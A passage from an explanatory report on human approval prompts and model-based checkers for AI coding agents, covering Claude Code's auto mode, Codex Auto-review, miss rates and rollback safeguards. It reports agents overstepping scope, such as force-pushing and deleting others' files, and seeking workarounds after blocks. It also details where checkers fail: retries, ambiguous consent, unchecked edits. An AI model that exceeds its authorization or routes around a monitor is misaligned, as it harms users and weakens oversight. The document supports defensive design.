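Requiring a response does not always help. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested alerts about prescribing warfarin together with nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The combination increases the risk of bleeding. The trial divided 1,963 clinicians into two groups. One group saw an ordinary commercial alert, and the other saw an alert that they had to respond to before going on. Clinicians left the drug off after 114 of 464 alerts that required a response (25%) and 154 of 560 ordinary alerts (28%). A nearly hard stop on another warfarin combination did far better, as described earlier, but it delayed treatment for four patients.

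One likely reason a required response failed here, when re-entering initials worked, is that the errors were of different kinds. A doctor who has opened the wrong record will agree at once that it is wrong, so the check only has to draw attention to it. But a doctor who prescribes a painkiller with warfarin has usually decided to, and may have a good reason, so having to respond does not change the decision. This matters for agents because many of their errors are bad plans, and a user who shares the mistaken belief behind a plan will confirm the action.

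Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-drug interaction alerts, according to a review of 44 studies by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

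These rates do not show how often clinicians make mistakes, because many of the alerts are irrelevant to the patient. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Differences in how researchers define "inappropriate" probably explain as much of this range as differences between clinicians do. Only five of the studies looked at what happened to patients.

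*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how irrelevant alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that could have prevented an injury. A gate's false alarm rate therefore affects its miss rate whenever a person makes the final decision.

### The 1,053-tester study

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they are asked to approve many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of it in coding agents. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command,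 and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such testers is probably between 12% and 16%. A checking model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

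The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A developer might take more care with a real database. But it probably helped the testers that they knew they were under evaluation and that the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may differ from a routine command by one character. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing approval prompts with its own checking model. Even allowing for these objections, the real detection rate is unlikely to be good if the testers achieved only 13.6%.

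Fatigue explains only part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% late in one, so most misses would remain even if nobody got tired. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, which would be a longer-lasting kind of fatigue. Others may have read the command and not understood it. The study could not separate these explanations. It also measured each person only once, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points, and those who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been less careful from the start.

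The delay used in the New York emergency departments kept most of its benefit for two years, even though clinicians saw roughly 30 dialogs a shift. They answered one short question, always in the same place, about a patient they had just seen, whereas an agent's approval prompts differ each time and often concern something the user has never looked at.

Many users stop answering prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have exchanged one kind of supervision for another, so skipping prompts isn't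 always careless. Interrupting works when a long programming task is drifting off course, but it is of little use against a deletion that takes a second.

### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of the individual commands they are asked to approve and 39% of the plans. Anthropic cites this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but rejection rates can't prove it because they don't measure how many dangerous requests people detect.

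A user's rejection rate doesn't measure how well they detect dangerous requests. Suppose two users each review 1,000 commands, one of which is dangerous, and each rejects 30. Both have a rejection rate of 3%, even if only one of them caught the dangerous command. A perfect reviewer would have rejected only that command, for a rate of 0.1%. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. To measure detection, a researcher must know which requests were dangerous, which is why the vendor in the 1,053-tester study planted the dangerous ones.

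Asking users to confirm a plan is easier to justify than asking them to confirm each action. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before the work starts and concerns the user's own goal, which the user knows best. Confirming it also replaces many small decisions with one larger one. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people wanted some checkpoints during a long task, and one participant said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job themselves.

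But an agent can still make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. "Find the user's job and cancel it" would have been a reasonable plan for the agent on the computing cluster, which went wrong only when it chose a job. A user who approves plans therefore still needs to confirm the few later actions that could do serious damage, including their exact targets.

### What people need to see

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only." The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

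*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this to compare four approval screens. Each screen was assigned 20 volunteers, and each volunteer received 12 requests, six safe and six unsafe. The last screen contained the same facts as the full log but combined them in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

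| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

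Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts may also have helped, but after adjustment the difference between the last two screens could have been from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of those two screens. The fuller screens also led people to refuse slightly more safe requests and roughly doubled the time per decision.

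Even the volunteers with the shortest description refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The tasks, the participants and the share of unsafe requests all differed. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so a volunteer had good reason to examine each one. In ordinary use, someone may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one appears. The best screen's 24.2% is therefore a poor forecast of its performance in ordinary use, although the ranking of the screens may well hold there.

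Showing people more text is not enough to make them catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. Hossain and colleagues also cite a study in which an interface helped people find errors faster but gave them false confidence. Their own screen links each statement in the summary to the recorded events behind it, so a reviewer who doubts a statement can check it.

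### Asking less often

Asking fewer questions is an obvious remedy for approval fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one way of doing this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and members of the third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

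The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) than people who approved each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Users in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

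Some of those users may have welcomed the extra action, in which case their approval arguably authorized it. But cutting the number of prompts by 40% did not make people better at refusing. Eighteen prompts in a whole day is also well below the number at which Anthropic's testers did worst. Fewer prompts save time, but a developer can't assume that people will examine the remaining ones more carefully.

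### Designing the request

The developer first decides which calls a person should confirm. Among the calls that the developer neither blocks nor allows automatically, asking a person is most useful when the action matters and the right answer depends on something the person knows, such as which customer they meant.

The request should then show the target, the effect, the scale and the route back, next to the user's original words. For the agent that moved to delete branches from a shared server, the screen might contain the following:

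| Item | What the user sees |
| --- | --- |
| Original request | "Clean up old branches" |
| Target | Branches on the shared server, including three that colleagues created |
| Effect | Removes them for the whole team, not only from this computer |
| Scale | 14 of 31 branches |
| Route back | Saved copies, which the user can restore for 30 days |

A user who meant only local copies would probably notice the second and third rows. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable. The harness should look up these facts on the server, because an agent that has misread the request will give a convincing description based on that misreading. As Hossain and colleagues recommend, the approval should cover only the exact inputs on the screen, and the harness should check again if any of them change.

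The photograph studies suggest adding something people recognize without effort. A refund request could show the customer's logo and last order, and a request for any action on a live system could have a red border. Such cues take the user no extra time, so they can appear on every request. Nobody seems to have tested them for agents.

#### When to require typing

Typed re-entry makes sense when a mistake would be severe, hard to undo and likely to involve the wrong target, as when an agent deletes a customer's account. The user should type the customer's name, from memory or from the original request, before seeing the agent's choice, and the harness should compare the two. If the agent's choice is on the screen, the user can copy it without thinking, and the names will match even if the agent has the wrong customer.

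Having the user type the target does not guard against a wrong action or a wrong parameter. Someone who correctly types "Jackson" may still approve a $40,000 refund that should have been $40. If the amount is the main risk, the user should type the amount. In the hospital studies, each re-entry took four to seven seconds, which is acceptable for a few requests a day but a burden for a hundred.

#### Who should approve

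The person who gave the instruction knows what it meant, and the owner of the affected files or accounts knows what would break. When these are different people, the developer should send the confirmation request to whichever of them could spot the likely error. A request to confirm a change to a supplier's bank details, for example, should go to someone in finance who can call the supplier on a known number.

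The approver also needs the authority and time to refuse. If nobody responds, the harness should treat that as a refusal and let the agent continue with other work. A refusal should cover the action's purpose as well as the command, since agents often look for another way to achieve it after being denied.

#### How many requests a person can handle

No study has established a safe number of confirmation requests. The New York clinicians handled about 30 dialogs a shift with a lasting benefit, but each took only seconds. Detection among Anthropic's testers was poor from the start and very poor after 50 prompts. About ten consequential requests a day seems a sensible starting point, but this is a guess based on little evidence.

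A company can find its own limit by copying the method of the 1,053-tester study. The company tells its staff that it will occasionally plant a dangerous request, makes sure approving one has no effect, and records how many they catch at different times of day. If staff miss most of the planted requests, the company needs better screens, fewer requests or a different gate.

### One hundred prompts a day

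Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve 100 actions a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer will see about 25 dangerous actions in a year of 250 working days. Assume the developer catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts of each day and 5% in the rest, which roughly matches Anthropic's result. The average is 11%, so the developer will stop about three of the 25 and approve the other 22.

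In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision time for the shortest description was 16.3 seconds. At that rate, the developer will spend 27 minutes a day on approvals. That is about 113 hours a year, or roughly 40 hours for each dangerous action caught. Many developers will click faster, but presumably not with better results.

Now suppose that rules select the ten riskiest actions each day for approval, and that these include 90% of the dangerous ones. The table compares the results.

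| Arrangement | Dangerous actions shown per year | Share caught | Number caught | Time per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 actions, short description | 25 | 11% | About 3 | 27 minutes |
| Ten riskiest, short description | 22.5 | 17% | About 4 | 3 minutes |
| Ten riskiest, facts organized by consequence | 22.5 | 76% | About 17 | 6 minutes |

Showing fewer prompts saves 24 minutes a day but catches only one more dangerous action a year. Better screens could make a much larger difference, but the 76% comes from volunteers who knew that danger was common. Even among the ten riskiest actions, fewer than one in 100 would be dangerous. The true figure is probably between 17% and 76%. At 40%, the developer would catch nine of the 25, so most dangerous actions would still need another safeguard.

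### Reasons to keep a person

People catch little, but one reason to ask for their approval is that they know things the system does not. A user knows which job is theirs, whether a customer has already complained by phone, and whether "old branches" includes last month's. Anthropic's testers worked in an unfamiliar environment and had little of this knowledge. People need it to spot a refund to the wrong customer, though they hardly need it to recognize a clearly dangerous command.

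People supervising an agent can also be usefully suspicious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But a reviewer who stops whenever something looks odd will also stop legitimate work. Participants also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

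Accountability is another reason to ask a person to confirm. When a payment goes to the wrong person, somebody has to explain what happened, compensate the customer and change the process. Requiring a named person to approve large payments makes it clear who is responsible, and that person may take more care if they expect to answer for the decision. But holding them responsible is fair only if they had a realistic chance to notice the error. It is unfair for a company to send an employee 100 prompts a day and then blame them for approving the bad one. The manager who decided how many prompts to send and what they would show should answer for that choice.

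A weak confirmation step can also make an agent less safe if a company gives the agent a broader credential because "a person approves everything." The credential should be as narrow as it would be without the approval. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is reasonable if such changes are rare enough for someone to examine each one properly.

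### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges the providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
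- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

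Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 postponed it, the National Law Review reports. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it will apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

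An agent that ranks job applicants will usually fall within these categories, but many coding and email agents will not. The article requires oversight to be effective, though it does not require a person to approve every action. A provider would struggle to argue that an approval button is effective oversight if users catch only one in seven dangerous actions.

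## Having a second model check the action

People approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown, so some developers now hand routine approvals to a second model. This model can review a tool call within seconds, and in Anthropic's tests it blocked dangerous commands just as often late in a session as early in one. However, it is weak at judging what the user has allowed.

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic released it in March 2026, made it the default for individual and team plans in August, and has since extended that default to interactive sessions on every plan.

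### Three tiers of actions

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, edits a file, and runs a command that uploads the new version to a shared server. Auto mode treats each of these actions differently.

The harness allows the agent to read the code because reading is on a fixed list of actions that cannot change anything. The harness also applies the developer's own rules at this point, and it blocks any action they forbid before any model checks it. Auto mode ignores overly broad permissions, such as one allowing every Python command, because an agent could use them to do almost anything without a check.

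The edit also passes, because the file is inside the project folder and the developer can review or reverse the change with version control. Edits to certain protected files are the only exception.

Everything else goes to the checking model, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic splits this check into two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the harness runs it. If it blocks the call, it gets the same material again and is told to reason carefully, and the second verdict is final. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

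The checker's instructions, written in ordinary language, list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, turning off logs and changing shared resources that the agent did not create, along with a few exceptions. By default, the checker trusts only the current project and the servers already connected to it. A company has to add its own storage and internal services to the trusted list, or the checker may treat a routine upload as a leak.

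Delegation needs a separate check. When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the instructions it writes appear where a user's request normally would. A checker that looked only at the second agent would mistake them for the user's. Auto mode therefore reviews the instructions before the second agent starts, when it can still compare them with the original request.

### What the checker sees

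The checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action by writing, for example, "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier." The harness also withholds tool outputs because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

Anthropic tried also giving the checker the agent's messages and the tool outputs, but it then did worse on a set of overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and contains more of the agent's framing. When the checker received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested.

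Withholding the outputs can deprive the checker of evidence it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic has since let the harness supply some facts. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code looks up whether there is any and passes the result to the checker.

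### False alarms and misses

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees and on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterward. The table applies the resulting rates to 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmless calls blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
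| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous calls allowed, of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocks that stop a dangerous call | About 1 in 90 | About 1 in 6 |

The second stage reviews only what the first has blocked, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. In this example, adding it lets through 809 more harmless calls and about one more dangerous call. If an unnecessary block wastes $1 of a developer's time, the second stage is worth having as long as the average dangerous action costs less than about $780.

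A developer building a two-stage checker could skip the second stage for the few kinds of action that do the most damage, such as deleting a customer database, and send whatever the first stage blocks to a person.

These figures are rough, because 17% of 52 actions is only about nine misses. The true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%, or between one and three of the ten dangerous calls. No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

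Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage, so the checker might do worse on new ones. The sample contains only actions that somebody noticed. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, the two stages together missed only 5.7%, perhaps because a leak is easier to recognize than a well-meant action that goes too far.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

A user tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code). The agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server and can destroy colleagues' work. The checker identifies the force-push as dangerous but allows it because the user asked for a cleanup.

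In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Sometimes it treated an earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The problem is hard because every request authorizes some steps the user did not list. Someone who asks for a bug fix expects the agent to run the tests. If the checker required an explicit instruction for each step, it would block most useful work.

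Anthropic's current rules require more specific approval for more dangerous actions. To approve an action on the block list, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, according to Anthropic's documentation, because it does not name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, no approval in the conversation is enough, and users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

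A model still has to interpret these rules, so they reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. The same applies to limits a user states in conversation. The checker will block an upload if the user has said "don't push," but the harness may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, as seems to have happened to Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold.

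### What happens after a block

When the checker blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

Most false alarms do little harm because the agent only has to make one more attempt. But an agent that persists with a harmful goal also gets more attempts. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide.

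Suppose the agent tries up to three versions of the same harmful action and each has a 17% chance of passing the check. If the second model's verdicts are independent, at least one version will pass 43% of the time. Its verdicts on similar commands are probably similar, so the real figure should be between 17% and 43%. A miss rate for single calls therefore understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

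Unattended runs have no person to ask. In March, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached either limit. By November, it refused the blocked action but let the agent continue. This is convenient for overnight jobs but weakens the protection against repeated attempts. Developers can have the harness report each denial to their own software, which could then stop the run.

The harness also needs a default for when the checker returns no usable verdict. Claude Code denies the call, which is the safer choice.

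### Results from August 2026

The strongest evidence that a checker can outperform routine human approval comes from the 1,053-tester study, in which the checker blocked 89% of the inserted dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The checker stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that the checker allowed. The comparison is experimental because the researchers chose when the dangerous command appeared, and the checker and the tester judged the same command. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about cases where the right decision depends on what the user meant.

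Anthropic also made an observational comparison of real auto mode and manual approval sessions from May and June 2026. It covered only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm was defined as harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual approval sessions.

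Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing. An even bigger problem is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not report how often it flagged each kind. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 auto mode sessions but only one in 300 manual ones, serious harm would have occurred in 0.024% of all auto mode sessions and 0.021% of manual ones, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

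A third test measured resistance to attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the checker in response. In an experimental comparison of the two versions, with no human reviewers, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The checker also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

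Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to measure prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the checker could have prevented very few. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the checker reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

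### OpenAI's Auto-review

In Codex, the agent works in a sandbox, and a checking model reviews only requests to do something outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the checker reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

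The checker denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and missed 9.7%. That miss rate is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, which came from real actions. The checker also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so it rarely interrupts people. The 0.9% it denied can't be treated as its false alarm rate, because users approve dangerous requests too.

The two companies disagree about what a checker should see. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex checker receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and it can look things up. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. This access helps the checker identify exactly what a command would affect, but also exposes it to persuasion and planted text.

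### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

Both companies tested their own products. Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks that leave the limits unclear.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to do things like cancel jobs or delete old files, without saying exactly which ones. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that the second tier lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, and 36.8% of all the actions that changed something skipped the checker this way. Such edits are usually harmless, but in these tasks some of the files recorded the state of the systems the agent was supposed to manage.

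Among the actions that reached the checker, the miss rate was still 70.3% and the false alarm rate was 31.9%. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with newer versions of three coding agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. They blocked authorized actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so they showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart.

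The researchers then looked for the reason and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that neither the request nor any tool output had mentioned. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say to delete only the user's own. The researchers added one sentence stating the limits and had each checker judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
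| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The rates for the original requests differ slightly from those above because the checkers judged the actions a second time.)

Under Anthropic's instructions, the checker should have blocked these deletions even though nobody had told it the rule, because anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The sentence about limits also came from the test's answer key, and few users would write one as complete.

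Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues replaced the Codex checker with a more capable OpenAI model, the replacement missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the original missed 77. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker in Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness treated each refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, unnecessary blocks rose from 23 to 134.

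The study also helps settle the disagreement about tool outputs. Across ten model settings, showing the outputs to the checker did not help when the request was vague, with a miss rate of 58% without them and 62% with them. When the request stated the limits, the outputs reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2% because they let the checker see who owned each job. These tests did not include planted text, so they do not measure how much harm showing the outputs would do under attack.

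Clear limits were not always enough. In one run, the Codex checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of those mentioned that the action was small or reversible, treating reversibility as a substitute for permission. A harness can prevent this by blocking every action that the checker rates as poorly authorized, whatever its risk.

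Examples also make rules clearer. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models built to return quick verdicts. OpenAI's model missed 12.3% of violations when it received only definitions of the rules and 1.9% when it also received examples. Its false alarm rate fell from 3.0% to 1.1%.

### Commands that hide their effects

Even with clear limits, a checker that reads only "python3 setup.py" knows no more than a user does about what the script will do.

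Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment with no network connection. A checking model then receives a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the harness keeps the changes. Otherwise, the harness restores the earlier state.

The agent did harm in 19.7% of 682 coding tasks with no approval step, 14.8% with Anthropic's auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Both the agent and the checker ran on other companies' models, so the 14.8% reflects auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. The run without approval also used a different harness. A fairer comparison kept the models and harness the same and replaced only auto mode's checker with Caper, which reduced the rate from 14.8% to 10.0%. On tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, the rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

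Running a command in advance added only about half a second to each approved command. This works for file changes, because the harness can discard them, but it can't test an email or a payment without sending it.

### Replacing routine approval

Trębacz and colleagues argue that approval prompts reduce security because frustrated users turn the checks off, write rules that allow almost everything, or approve commands they do not understand. A checker that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement over any of these.

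When auto mode appeared, the software developer Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that a model's verdicts are not deterministic. He said he would rather have a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules. Yang and colleagues' results support his objection. When the Claude Code checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

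After Anthropic published its August results, Willison accepted that a checker is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

There is less disagreement about high-stakes actions. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of them, OpenAI says its checker does not guarantee security, and Wu and colleagues recommend both sandboxing and human review. The remaining dispute is whether a checker should be the main barrier during ordinary work. Codex's checker reviews actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, whereas Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting, so a user can rely on the checker alone.

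A checker that misses 17% of the actions it should catch does better than a human reviewer who catches fewer than 83% of them. No study of routine prompts suggests that people come close to 83%, so the case for a checker is strong for these prompts.

A second model's check is much weaker when the answer depends on something only the user knows. The checkers mostly guessed wrong about which experiment files belonged to the user, who could have answered at once. The best time to ask the user is before the work starts. When Yang and colleagues gave the agents the same statement of limits at the beginning of each task, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

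A fixed rule is still better than a checker for actions that the agent should never take. Claude Code applies such rules before the checker sees the call, and users can also require an approval prompt for particular commands. These rules match text, so Anthropic warns that one requiring a prompt before "git push" will miss an upload command that the agent writes differently.

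## Limiting and repairing the damage

Every gate described so far lets some harmful actions through. Developers can limit how much damage one mistake can do and keep a way to repair it. Most of these safeguards don't depend on detecting the mistake beforehand, so they can help even when the agent, the checking model and the user all rely on the same false assumption.

Suppose an online bookshop asks its agent to close accounts that have been inactive for three years and to email the owners. By "inactive", the shop means that nobody has logged in. The agent instead judges inactivity by the last purchase and selects 2,000 accounts, 300 of which belong to customers who still log in to read e-books they bought years ago. Closing accounts is part of the agent's job, and no single closure looks suspicious.

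### Preview and delay

A preview shows what an action would do without doing it. For the account closures, the harness would take three steps:

1. Run the agent's selection and save the resulting list, without closing anything.
2. Show a person the number of accounts, along with facts that could expose a mistake, such as each account's last login.
3. After approval, close only the accounts on the saved list, and skip any whose owner has logged in since.

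The total of 2,000 would probably not reveal the error, but a column of login dates from last week might.

Some tools have a built-in preview mode. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud services and are instructed to preview commands whenever the tool allows it. Having the harness run the preview is safer, because an agent can skip an instruction. Previews also tend to show only direct effects, so a preview of a database change may not show the email that the change will trigger.

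The harness can queue the emails. When the agent calls the email tool, the harness stores the message, tells the agent that the message is queued, and sends it after 30 minutes unless someone cancels it. Someone has to check the queue during those 30 minutes. Clinicians who order for the wrong patient often notice within minutes, but the bookshop's agent has no reason to reconsider, so an unwatched queue only delays the mistake. A queue also doesn't suit work that needs a quick reply.

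The harness can wait until the end of the task instead of for a fixed period. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps local changes in a temporary copy and outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the task as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message. The system records which results came from which, so it can trace the key from the logs to the message before it sends anything.

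In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before their effects became permanent, while simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14. Every workflow involved several tools and a known violation, which suits a system like Cordon that checks whole tasks. Cordon would probably have released the bookshop's emails, since no policy forbids telling customers that the shop has closed their accounts.

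### Soft deletion and saved copies

With soft deletion, the agent's "close account" tool marks an account as closed and hides it, but keeps the data. Staff can reopen the account within, say, 30 days. After that, a separate program permanently deletes the data, using a credential that the agent doesn't have. Otherwise, the agent could close an account by mistake and then permanently delete its data. STRATUS similarly replaces each file deletion with a move to a backup volume.

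The retention period has to be longer than the time it takes people to notice a mistake. The Philadelphia police learned of the invented murder tip after nearly 12 weeks, by which time a 30-day trash folder would have been empty. Keeping data longer takes more storage, and privacy law may require a company to delete personal data when a customer asks.

Saving the prior state protects against edits as well as deletions. The order of the steps matters:

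1. Copy everything the call will change.
2. Confirm that the copy exists and is readable.
3. Make the change.
4. Record what the agent changed, so that a later repair can tell its work from other people's.

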